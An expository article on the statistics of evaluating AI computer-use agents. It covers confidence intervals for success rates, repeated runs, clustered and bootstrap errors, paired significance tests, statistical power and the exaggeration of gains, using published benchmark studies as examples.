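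They say these human verdicts agree with their model judges, because both rank the three agents in the same order. But their own agent leads the second by only one task, with 34 successes to 33. The two would have tied if the annotator had judged one of its successes a failure.

Close results like this are also common on public leaderboards. On the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, the evaluations in second to sixth place have success rates between 40.0% and 38.3%, a difference of five tasks out of 300. The leaderboard lists the accuracy and cost of each evaluation, but no confidence intervals to help readers judge whether the order is meaningful.

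## How uncertain is a success rate measured on so few tasks?

One of the agents that Bishop and colleagues tested completed 62 of its 135 tasks, or 45.9%. It would probably have scored a little higher or lower on another 135 tasks of the same kind, so this score only approximates its true success rate on all such tasks.

### Calculating the interval

If each task has one verdict and the tasks are independent of one another, the standard error has a simple formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the result beside every score:

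standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. For 62 successes on 135 tasks, it is √(0.459 × 0.541 / 135) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks, or 540.

The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It works well enough near 50% but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an agent fails all 50 tasks in a test, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent can never succeed. If it succeeds at one of the 50, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates.

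The Wald interval is flawed because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is itself affected by luck. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, instead calculates a standard error for each possible true rate and includes every rate for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors. For the agent with no successes in 50 tasks, a true rate of 5% would give a standard error of 3.1 points. A score of zero would then be only 1.6 standard errors away, so the interval includes 5%. It excludes 10%, because zero would be 2.4 standard errors below that rate. The interval's upper limit is 7.1%.

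Nobody has to try every rate, because the interval has a formula, with z = 1.96:

center = ( p + z²/(2n) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) )

| Successes | Success rate | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | 2% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| 17 of 50 | 34% | 20.9% to 47.1% | 22.4% to 47.8% |
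| 62 of 135 | 45.9% | 37.5% to 54.3% | 37.7% to 54.3% |
| 116 of 116 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 96.8% to 100% |

Bishop and colleagues' agent therefore has a true success rate between roughly 38% and 54%. An agent that scores 34% on one of their 50-task collections could have a true success rate anywhere from just over a fifth to almost half.

Perfect scores like the one in the last row now occur. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* that by November 2026 the public leaderboard for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks listed five systems at 100%, each from a single trial. Their final system solved every task at least once in three runs, for which they give a Wilson interval of 96.8% to 100%. An earlier version also had a perfect score on the ten tasks that needed a particular emulator, but the interval for that score starts at 72.2% because there were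 so few tasks.

In simulations, researchers set the true success rate themselves, so they can check how often each method's interval contains it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that with 100 tasks, Wald intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, a small shortfall. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true rate, their coverage is often below 90% and sometimes near 60%. Wilson intervals stayed close to their intended coverage in both studies.

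The Wald interval did worst in a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, in which agents attempted one exact version of a task three times. It contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. Three runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail, and then the Wald interval has no width. The exact figure depends on the simulation's assumption that every task has some chance of success and some chance of failure. If an agent can never do a task, an interval of 0% to 0% is correct.

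### The same goals again, or different goals?

Sun and colleagues evaluated Meta's 3-billion-parameter agent three times, and its score varied by only 0.4 points. But testing on only 309 goals gives its 44.3% success rate a standard error of about 2.8 points, seven times as large, and a 95% interval of 39% to 50%.

Both figures are right. The 0.4 points is how much the score changes when people repeat the evaluation on the same goals, so it suits a developer who wants to know whether a rerun of the benchmark would give the same number. The 2.8 points is how far the score is likely to be from the agent's success rate over all goals of this kind, which is the uncertainty that matters to someone who wants to know how often the agent succeeds on a phone.

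*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between repeats prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Repeats alone are enough to measure the uncertainty only if the questions in the test are the only ones that matter, as in a driving test with published questions. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5's score on web tasks as 76.4% ± 0.63, where 0.63 is the spread across three runs. With only 65 tasks, the standard error is about 5.3 points. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also calculates its interval from repeats, but states that the interval covers only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks.

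Even as a measure of repeatability, 0.4 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only three scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the data are compatible with a typical variation of anywhere from 0.2 to 2.5 points. The total can also stay the same while many individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), one agent scored 52.5% in both of its runs on 278 tasks, but 48 tasks had different results in the two runs, half changing from success to failure and half from failure to success. If an agent's results changed as often on 309 goals, its score would typically vary by about 1.7 points. Sun and colleagues could have learned more from the same three evaluations by counting how many goals changed result. Wang makes the general point that results for individual questions give a much better estimate of this variation than the spread of a few totals.

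Other agents' scores have varied more between runs than those of Meta's agent. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.9 points across three random seeds on AndroidWorld, but only 0.7 points on MobileWorld. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

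Making the model's choices deterministic doesn't remove this variation. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried it with three agents on OSWorld, and all three still solved some tasks in one run but not in the next. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes some of the causes. The clock, notifications and web content differ between runs from the first screenshot onward, and a slow-loading window can change what a click does.

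### Why extra runs soon stop helping

The between-task variance measures how much an agent's chance of success differs from task to task, and the within-task variance measures how much luck affects a single run of a typical task. The variance of the success rate, which is the square of its standard error, combines them:

variance = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × runs per task)

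More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second.

Suppose one agent always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both score about 50%, and one run per task isn't enough to tell them apart. The first agent's variance is all between tasks, so repeating runs doesn't make its measured success rate more certain. The second agent's variance is all within tasks, so running each task twice reduces uncertainty as much as doubling the number of tasks.

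The intraclass correlation shows where an agent lies between these extremes. It is the share of variance that lies between tasks:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation equals 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. Two runs per task are enough to estimate it. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the within-task variance for that task. The *ComponentBench* agent's runs disagreed on 17.3% of tasks, so its within-task variance was about 0.086. Its total variance at a 52.5% success rate was 0.249, which leaves 0.163 between tasks and gives an intraclass correlation of 0.65.

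The next table applies that value to an agent with a 45.9% success rate on 135 tasks. The judging hours assume two annotators who each spend five minutes on each run, as in the earlier cost example.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Judging hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 1 | 22.5 | 4.3 points |
| 135 | 2 | 45 | 3.9 points |
| 135 | 3 | 67.5 | 3.8 points |
| 135 | 5 | 112.5 | 3.6 points |
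| 135 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 270 | 1 | 45 | 3.0 points |

Running each task five times requires five times as much judging but reduces the standard error by only 0.7 points. Doubling the number of tasks reduces it more than any number of repeat runs would.

Repeats can narrow an interval by at most 1 minus the square root of the intraclass correlation, or 19% in this example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for language models on 99 programming problems. It was 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran most of its agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and found a much wider range. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions,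 which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time.

| Source | Tasks | Intraclass correlation | Most that repeats can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA questions | 0.30 to 0.77 | 12% to 45% |
| Favreau and colleagues, earlier version | AndroidWorld | 0.48 | 31% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 0.57 to 0.78 | 11% to 25% |
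| *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini | Web interface tasks | 0.65 | 19% |
| Zhou and colleagues, median model | Programming problems | 0.74 | 14% |

The three middle rows are estimates from published results of repeated runs. Favreau and colleagues' system succeeded in only one of two runs on 17 of the 116 tasks, but task details such as names and dates changed between runs, which makes the runs less alike. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Claude succeeded in 70.2% of runs and solved 61.2% of tasks in all three, which gives only a range for the correlation. Taken at face value, the 0.4-point spread on DigiData-Bench would imply a correlation of 0.98, far above the others, which is another reason to suspect that changes in opposite directions canceled out.

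Some studies count every run as a separate task, which overstates the value of repeats. With five runs of 135 tasks, the standard error formula then uses n = 675 and gives 1.9 points, when the correct figure in the example is 3.6. Miller warns against this because several attempts at one question are not independent. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula but later give the correct one. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for reruns of the same problems.

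Repeated runs still help show how reliable an agent is. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' study, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% all ten times. Repeats also reduce uncertainty more when two agents are compared on the same tasks, because much of the variance between tasks cancels out.

### Tasks that share an app

All these calculations assume that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same app tend to succeed or fail together, and DigiData-Bench has about eight goals per app.

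Miller's solution is the clustered standard error, which adjusts the ordinary variance for every pair of tasks in the same group. The variance goes up when both results are above average or both are below, and goes down when one is above and the other below. For groups of equal size, this multiplies the ordinary standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of tasks per group and r is the correlation between two tasks in a group. If r were 0.1 on DigiData-Bench, the standard error would rise from 2.8 to 3.7 points. If all the goals in an app succeeded or failed together, it would be 8.2 points, the same as for 37 independent goals. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

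D'Oro and colleagues use a different method, the hierarchical bootstrap. In a bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws random samples from a study's own results and records how much the score varies, as Zhang and colleagues did for their fruit-fly benchmark. In the hierarchical version, the sampling follows the structure of the benchmark. D'Oro and colleagues' benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 apps with 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as sending a certain amount of money to a certain person. Each scenario has many configurations, which combine particular amounts and names with stored data, a visual theme and a starting screen. An agent can attempt each configuration several times. The computer then works as follows:

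1. Within each app, it draws as many scenarios as the app has, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each scenario it has drawn, it resamples the task details, data, themes and starting screens.
3. Within each configuration, it resamples the runs.
4. It averages the results for each app, then averages the 15 apps with equal weight.
5. It repeats all this 1,000 times and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

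To test the method, D'Oro and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations of 15 apps, with eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. They based the success rates on real DigiWorld results. When the bootstrap resampled only the runs, its 95% intervals contained the true score in 17% of the evaluations. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling scenarios too raised it to 95%.

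Each simulated evaluation had 9,720 runs but only 120 scenarios, which differed greatly in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 25 points. An interval that ignores the choice of scenarios therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty. But in another simulation, where scenarios differed by only 8 points, the full bootstrap's intervals contained the true score every time, which means they were wider than necessary.

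The bootstrap does not resample the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues regard their 15 apps as a deliberate selection. Its intervals therefore apply only to those apps, whereas Miller's clustered standard error treats the groups as a random sample of a larger population. The choice of apps can greatly affect the success rate. The DigiData agent that scored 44.3% overall succeeded at 49.5% of goals in apps from its training data, but only 20.4% in new kinds of app.

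The method also needs several tasks per app. Bishop and colleagues had 135 tasks in 48 apps and websites, fewer than three each on average. If an app has only one task, every resample contains that same task, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of task. Resampling whole apps would suit their data better. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from clustered standard errors were also unreliable with small samples. They recommend Bayesian methods, which combine the data with an explicit prior assumption about which success rates are plausible.

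### What no interval includes

A confidence interval applies to the pool of tasks that the researchers sampled from, which may differ from what people want done. The 85 tasks that Bishop and colleagues drew from public collections are evidence about the rest of those collections, but not about whether the collections resemble ordinary phone use. Sun and colleagues chose goals partly for being particularly interesting. If users mostly ask for dull things, the agent's success rate in practice could be well outside the interval of 39% to 50%, and judging more goals of the same kind would only narrow the interval. The intervals are also calculated as if every verdict were correct.

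An interval also doesn't show how the agent succeeded. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful run on each task, then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats them exactly, without any input from the screen. On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model it copied. On 96 phone tasks from MobileWorld, it scored 41.5%, compared with 32.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

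The script can beat the model whose actions it replays because it keeps only the successful attempts. If a model succeeds at a task one time in three, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. When every run starts from the same screen with the same data, repeating a successful attempt should work almost every time. On DigiWorld, where the data, appearance and starting screen vary, the script scored 6.9%, compared with 45.7% for Claude. The script completed little beyond simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

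This shows that an agent can get a high score on OSWorld without understanding anything on the screen, and that you can't tell from the score alone whether the agent understood it. The interval around the score doesn't help, because on OSWorld's 369 tasks it would be about five points either side for both the script and the model. An annotator asked only whether the task was done would also pass the script's successful runs. The result doesn't show that Claude had memorized OSWorld, since the script had recordings of the test tasks themselves.

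## How large must a gain be before a study can detect it?

A developer who has changed an agent usually wants to know whether the new version is better. The most efficient test is a paired comparison, in which both versions attempt the same tasks.

### Only disagreements count

Suppose annotators judge two versions of an agent on the same 50 tasks, with these results:

| | Old version succeeds | Old version fails |
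|---|---|---|
| New version succeeds | 14 tasks | 9 tasks |
| New version fails | 3 tasks | 24 tasks |

The old version succeeds at 17 tasks (34%) and the new one at 23 (46%), a gain of 12 percentage points. The two versions have the same result on 38 tasks, so all the evidence about which is better comes from the 12 discordant tasks, on which exactly one version succeeds.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 if the versions were equally good. Each discordant task would then be equally likely to favor either version, like a fair coin flip. Twelve fair coin flips split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 14.6% of the time. That is well above 5%, so the gain is not statistically significant.

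The paired permutation test that Bishop and colleagues used, which swaps the "old" and "new" labels at random, also gives 14.6%. Swapping makes no difference where both versions had the same result, so only the 12 discordant tasks matter. Of the 4,096 ways to assign their labels, 598 give a difference of six tasks or more in either direction. The permutation test also works for partial credit, whereas McNemar's test needs each task to be scored as a success or failure.

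Researchers often use an approximation to McNemar's test. If b tasks favor the new version and c favor the old one, they calculate (b − c)² / (b + c) and call the difference significant if the result is above 3.84. Here the result is 36 / 12 = 3. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a version that first subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, which gives 2.1 and comes closer to the exact test. In borderline cases, the choice of test can determine whether a difference counts as significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models whose difference on a reading test was significant by the approximation (p = .049) but not by the exact test (p = .054).

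If the new version had won six tasks and lost none, its gain would still be 12 points, but the result would be significant (p = .031). Six is the smallest number of discordant tasks that can produce a significant result, because five would all favor the same version by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold. The smallest gain that can be significant in the exact test is therefore six tasks, or 12 points on 50 tasks and 4.4 points on 135.

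*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) applied this limit to seven agent benchmarks. The smallest, AssistantBench, had results for 33 tasks, so the limit was 18.2 points. The best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so no difference between two agents could have been significant.

### The minimum detectable gain

To calculate how precisely a study measures a gain, give each task a score of +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old version succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every discordant task has a squared score of 1 and every other task has 0, so the average square is simply d, the share of tasks that are discordant. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n:

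variance of the gain ≈ (d − gain²) / n

In the example, d is 0.24 and the gain is 0.12, so the standard error is √((0.24 − 0.0144) / 50), or 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain runs from about −1 to 25 points.

A measured gain is significant if it is at least about 1.96 standard errors above zero. But if the true gain were exactly that large, the measured gain would fall short of the threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. The total is 2.8 standard errors:

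minimum detectable gain = 2.8 × √( (d − gain²) / n )

The gain appears on both sides, but solving for it gives √(7.85d / (n + 7.85)). Turned around, the formula gives the number of tasks needed to detect a chosen gain:

tasks needed = 7.85 × (d − gain²) / gain²

The next table applies these formulas to samples like those in published studies. The last column is for two agents that attempt different tasks and each succeed about 40% of the time.

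| Tasks | d = 0.10 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.40 | Different tasks for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not detectable | 18 points | 23 points | 27 points |
| 135 | 7 points | 12 points | 15 points | 17 points |
| 309 | 5 points | 8 points | 10 points | 11 points |
| 600 | 4 points | 6 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| Tasks needed to detect 5 points | 310 | 780 | 1,250 | 1,500 per agent |

If one agent succeeds and the other fails on a quarter of tasks, a study the size of Bishop and colleagues' can reliably detect a gain of about 12 percentage points, and one the size of Sun and colleagues' can detect about 8. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 780 tasks, more than any human-judged study described earlier used. Miller calculates in a similar way that detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests of language models should have at least 1,000.

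These figures are slightly optimistic. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) calculated the power of the exact test and found that the usual approximation understates the minimum detectable gain by half a point to a point. The formula also assumes that every verdict is correct and that tasks are independent, but tasks in the same app are not.

### What pairing saves

If two agents each succeeded at 40% of tasks and their results were unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of the tasks. In practice they disagree less often, because some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both. Pairing takes advantage of this. When the agents disagree on 25% of tasks (d = 0.25), a paired study needs about half as many tasks as an unpaired study needs for each agent. In Kotawala's data on 40 pairs of language models, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions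 as the paired one.

Pairing requires no extra data if the study already runs both agents on the same tasks. But a reader who has only the two success rates can't do the paired test, because the rates don't show how many tasks each agent completed that the other failed. Researchers can fix this by publishing the verdict on every task, or at least the four numbers in a table like the one above.

Kotawala also warns that researchers planning paired studies may calculate too few tasks. Several standard calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so users may try to adjust the sample size by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the agents' results. With three of the five tools tested, this gives about half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

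### How often do two agents disagree?

The smallest gain a study can detect depends heavily on the share of discordant tasks, which nobody knows exactly before the study. That share depends partly on how different the agents are. Liu and Han ran coding agents on 45 difficult programming tasks. A median of 26% of tasks changed result when they replaced the model, compared with 13% when they kept the model and replaced the harness (the surrounding software that gives the model its tools and instructions).

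Rerunning the same agent also changed 13%. Much of the disagreement between two similar agents is therefore luck. Two runs of one *ComponentBench* agent disagreed on 17.3% of tasks, so this can happen with computer-use agents too. If a modified version of that agent disagreed with the original equally often, the study could detect a gain of about 7 points with its 278 tasks.

More disagreement makes a gain of a given size harder to detect, but a study also needs enough discordant tasks to detect any gain at all. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks and 14% disagreement, a study cannot reach 80% power for a difference of any size. Even if every discordant task favored the same agent, the test would detect the difference only 62% of the time, because there would often be fewer than six such tasks, which is too few to detect a difference. With 447 tasks, the minimum detectable difference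 is 5.2 points.

A gain is easiest to detect when the change fixes some failures and breaks nothing, so that d equals the gain. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point gain then takes 157 tasks, about a fifth of the 780 in the table. With that paper's own 60 tasks, the chance of detecting it was 7.9%. Few changes to a computer-use agent are likely to be this one-sided, because even an unchanged agent fails some tasks that it passed on an earlier run.

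For less similar agents, Srinivasan and Menzies simulated comparisons using the disagreements they observed and found minimum detectable gaps of 20.7 points on 48 coding tasks and 13.3 points on 165 questions from GAIA. The formula gives about the same values if d is 0.3 for the coding tasks and 0.4 for GAIA, so 0.25 is not a pessimistic assumption. On the coding tasks, the best run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than one that cost $34.16. The seven-task difference was not significant, so we can't tell from these data whether the more expensive agent is better.

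Researchers can estimate d in advance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) suggests using the two systems' results on separate development data, or the rate of disagreement in earlier comparisons of similar systems. It also recommends calculating power for a range of plausible values. It warns against calculating power from the gain observed in the same study, because the result only restates the study's p-value. A better choice is the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

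They applied this approach to GLUE, a collection of language tests, and found that the three smallest test sets couldn't reliably detect gains of the size researchers typically reported on them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found the same problem in tests of video understanding. With 200 questions, the smallest gains it could detect when comparing ways to select video frames were 8.3 to 10.4 points, but the gains reported in that literature were 1 to 5 points.

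The gains now common in research on computer-use agents are also near or below these limits. *PACT* (2026), which trains agents to act consistently with their own plans, reports 80 successes on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, compared with 70 for the weakest of three other versions. On OSWorld's 369 tasks, the totals were 163 and 151. By the exact test, the AndroidWorld gain is significant only if the two versions' outcomes differed on at most 20 tasks (17%), and the OSWorld gain only if they differed on at most 30 (8%). The first is possible, but the second would require the two versions to agree more closely than two runs of the same *ComponentBench* agent did.

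### What can the Google study's p-values tell us?

Bishop and colleagues tested their self-description technique with three prompting methods. Zero-shot prompting gives the model instructions but no worked examples, CoT-SC has it reason step by step and draws eight answers, and ReAct alternates reasoning with actions. The p-value of a paired permutation test depends only on the gain and the number of discordant tasks. Since they report the gain and the p-value, readers can infer the number of discordant tasks.

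| Prompting method | Successes without and with the technique | Gain | p-value | Discordant tasks (inferred) | 95% interval for the gain (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 38 and 62 | 24 tasks (17.8 points) | .0002 | About 40 (30%) | 9.1 to 26.5 points |
| CoT-SC | 38 and 57 | 19 tasks (14.1 points) | .0041 | About 41 (30%) | 5.1 to 23.1 points |
| ReAct | 48 and 59 | 11 tasks (8.1 points) | .078 | About 33 (24%) | −0.1 to 16.4 points |

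The last two columns are inferences, not published results. The discordant counts are those whose exact p-values come closest to the published ones (.0002, .0043 and .080). The small mismatches would be expected if the published tests used a random sample of the possible label swaps instead of all of them. The true counts could differ by a few tasks, but this would not change the overall pattern. Probably 25% to 30% of tasks were discordant, and in the zero-shot comparison the technique gained about 32 tasks and lost about 8.

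The first two gains are larger than the 12 or 13 points that this sample can reliably detect, although their intervals are wide. With zero-shot prompting, the true gain could be from about 9 to 26 points. The ReAct result is ambiguous because its interval includes both no gain and a gain of 16 points, which would be very useful. A study would need about 280 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8.1 points at this rate of disagreement.

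The results also don't show that the technique works with the first two methods but not with ReAct, because one result can be significant and another not when the underlying gains are the same. The zero-shot gain is 9.6 points larger than the ReAct gain, but the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points if the two comparisons were independent. Because they share tasks, it could be somewhat smaller or larger.

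### What three gains in the same direction add

All three comparisons favor the technique, but the direction alone is not very strong evidence. If the technique had no effect, three independent comparisons would still all favor it one time in eight, and comparisons that share the same tasks could do so more often.

The size of the gains, which average 13.3 points, is more informative. In the worst case, where the three results were perfectly correlated, the average would have a standard error of about 4.4 points and would still be three standard errors above zero (p of about .002). If the results were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 points. So the study provides good evidence that the technique helps on average across the three methods, though it can't establish that it helps with ReAct. All the agents used the same model, Google's PaLM 2, so the three comparisons provide little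 evidence about whether the technique would help with other models.

### What testing several outcomes takes away

Bishop and colleagues compared the agents on four outcomes: success, partial completion, success with correct stopping, and stopping too early. With three prompting methods, that makes 12 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%.

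If the agent must also stop without taking extra steps, there is convincing evidence of a gain for only one of the three methods. The zero-shot gain is still large, at 21 tasks (p = .0009), but the gains with CoT-SC and ReAct are only seven tasks each, and neither is significant (p = .31 for both).

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests the threshold is .0042, so the CoT-SC success result, with a p-value of .0041, barely passes. All eight results that were significant before the correction remain so. Readers can check this because the paper reports every outcome, including those without a clear improvement. If a paper reported only its best outcome, readers would not know how many tests to correct for.

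Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. With 135 tasks and d = 0.25, the minimum detectable gain rises from 11.7 points for one test to 13.4 for three and 15.2 for 12. A study can avoid most of this loss by naming one main outcome in advance and treating the others as supporting evidence.

Correcting for multiple comparisons has a much larger effect on a leaderboard, where readers may compare any agent with any other. Srinivasan and Menzies had 34 runs on their 48 coding tasks, or 561 possible pairs. Without a correction, 36.9% of the pairs were not significantly different. With the Bonferroni correction, this rose to 62.6%. They preferred the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to limit the share of false findings among the significant results instead of preventing even one. With it, 40.1% of the pairs were not significantly different.

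Entries ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are especially hard to distinguish. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) used exact McNemar tests to compare neighbors among the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference between any two, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. That benchmark has 500 tasks, more than most tests of computer-use agents.

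### Partial credit can reveal smaller changes

In a success rate, an agent that completes six of seven parts of a task counts as a failure, just like one that never opens the right app. Partial completion is the share of favorable answers an annotator gives to questions about the parts of the task, so it uses more of the information in the trajectory.

| Prompting method | Gain in success | p-value | Gain in partial completion | p-value |
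|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.8 points | .0002 | 11.1 points | Below .001 |
| CoT-SC | 14.1 points | .0041 | 8.9 points | Below .001 |
| ReAct | 8.1 points | .078 | 9.6 points | Below .001 |

All three gains in partial completion were clearly significant, although only the ReAct gain was larger than the corresponding gain in success. They reached significance because differences in partial completion vary less from task to task. On a discordant task, the success score rises or falls by 1, while partial completion may change by only a seventh or a half. For ReAct, a p-value below .001 implies a standard error of at most about 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 for success. To measure success that precisely, the study would have needed at least twice as many tasks.

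Scoring partial completion makes the study more precise, but it also changes what the study measures. In the shopping-cart task, an agent earns two sevenths of the credit for opening Chrome and reaching the site, although the user would have gained almost nothing. A technique could therefore raise partial completion by helping agents through the first few steps without increasing the number of finished tasks. The partial-completion results are good evidence that the technique helps ReAct agents make progress, but only indirect evidence that it helps them succeed more often. Writing the questions before seeing any results and using the same ones for every agent makes it harder to choose questions that suit a particular result.

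Researchers can also give agents partial credit for tasks they solve in only some runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents three times on each OSWorld task. They used McNemar's test to compare the number of tasks an agent solved in all three runs, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of the size of each change, to compare the number of successful runs per task. When they clarified the instructions for the model Kimi 2.5, it solved a net nine more tasks in all three runs, which was not a statistically significant gain. The number of successful runs per task rose by an average of 0.14, which was statistically significant.

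But the more detailed measure isn't always more sensitive. With clarified instructions, the number of tasks Claude solved in all three runs rose by a net 22, which was significant, but the increase in successful runs per task was not. The two tests measure different changes, and here the technique mostly helped Claude solve tasks in every run that it had previously solved in only some. Researchers should choose the main test beforehand, because running both and emphasizing whichever is significant gives them two chances to find an effect.

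### Why significant gains from small studies are usually too large

Besides missing real gains, a study with low power tends to overstate the gains it detects. Suppose a change truly improves an agent by 5 points, and a study tests it on 135 tasks with d = 0.25. The measured gain has a standard error of 4.3 points, so it must be at least about 8.4 points to be significant. The study's power is about 21%, and every significant positive result overstates the true gain. These results average about 11 points, more than twice the true gain.

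This happens without any mistake or dishonesty in the study itself. Across all possible repetitions, the measured gains average 5 points, which is the true gain. But if researchers publish only the significant results, readers see just the repetitions in which chance inflated the gain.

Andrew Gelman and John Carlin proposed in 2014 that researchers calculate this risk alongside power. They call the exaggeration a Type M error, for magnitude, and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. In this example, a Type S error is very unlikely if the true gain is 5 points. If the true gain is only 2 points, the study would find a significant difference about 7.5% of the time. About one in ten of those differences would favor the old version, and the rest would show an average gain of about 10 points, five times the true value.

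In an example from Gelman and Carlin, retold in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a study has 6% power. Its significant results overstate the effect 9.7-fold on average, and 24% of them have the wrong sign. Low power is not unusual in other fields. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the medical trials it examined had a median power of 13%, at which significant results overstate the effect 2.9-fold on average.

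Exaggerated gains also lead to follow-up studies that are too small. If the developer in the 135-task example believes the 11-point result and plans a follow-up to detect a gain that large, the formula gives a sample size of only about 155 tasks. That study would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the true 5-point gain. If it doesn't detect the gain, people may conclude that there was no improvement, when the improvement was real but smaller than reported.

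The Google study's zero-shot result is less vulnerable to this problem than one that barely passes the threshold. Its gain of 17.8 points is about four standard errors above zero, so it would probably have been significant even if chance had made it somewhat smaller. The CoT-SC gain is about three standard errors above zero and may be more exaggerated.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Exaggeration gets worse when developers try many versions of an agent and report the best one. Suppose someone tests ten new prompts on the same 135 tasks, none is better than the original, and any two prompts disagree on a quarter of the tasks. The best of the ten will beat the original by 4.7 points on average, or about six tasks. There is also about a 14% chance that at least one will appear significantly better, compared with 2.5% for a single new prompt.

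When a developer tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, its score on the tasks used to choose it is biased upwards. Trying many prompts is still a sensible way to improve an agent, and the best-scoring one is a good choice if there is no other information. But to measure its gain fairly, the developer has to test it against the original on tasks that weren't used to choose it. If that is too expensive, the developer can at least report how many versions they tried, so that readers can judge how much the selection may have inflated the result.

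Repeating a comparison can reveal that a significant difference in one run was due to luck. Liu and Han twice ran three harnesses with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 coding tasks. In the first run, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one scored 3.4 points below another, and the difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .024). Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

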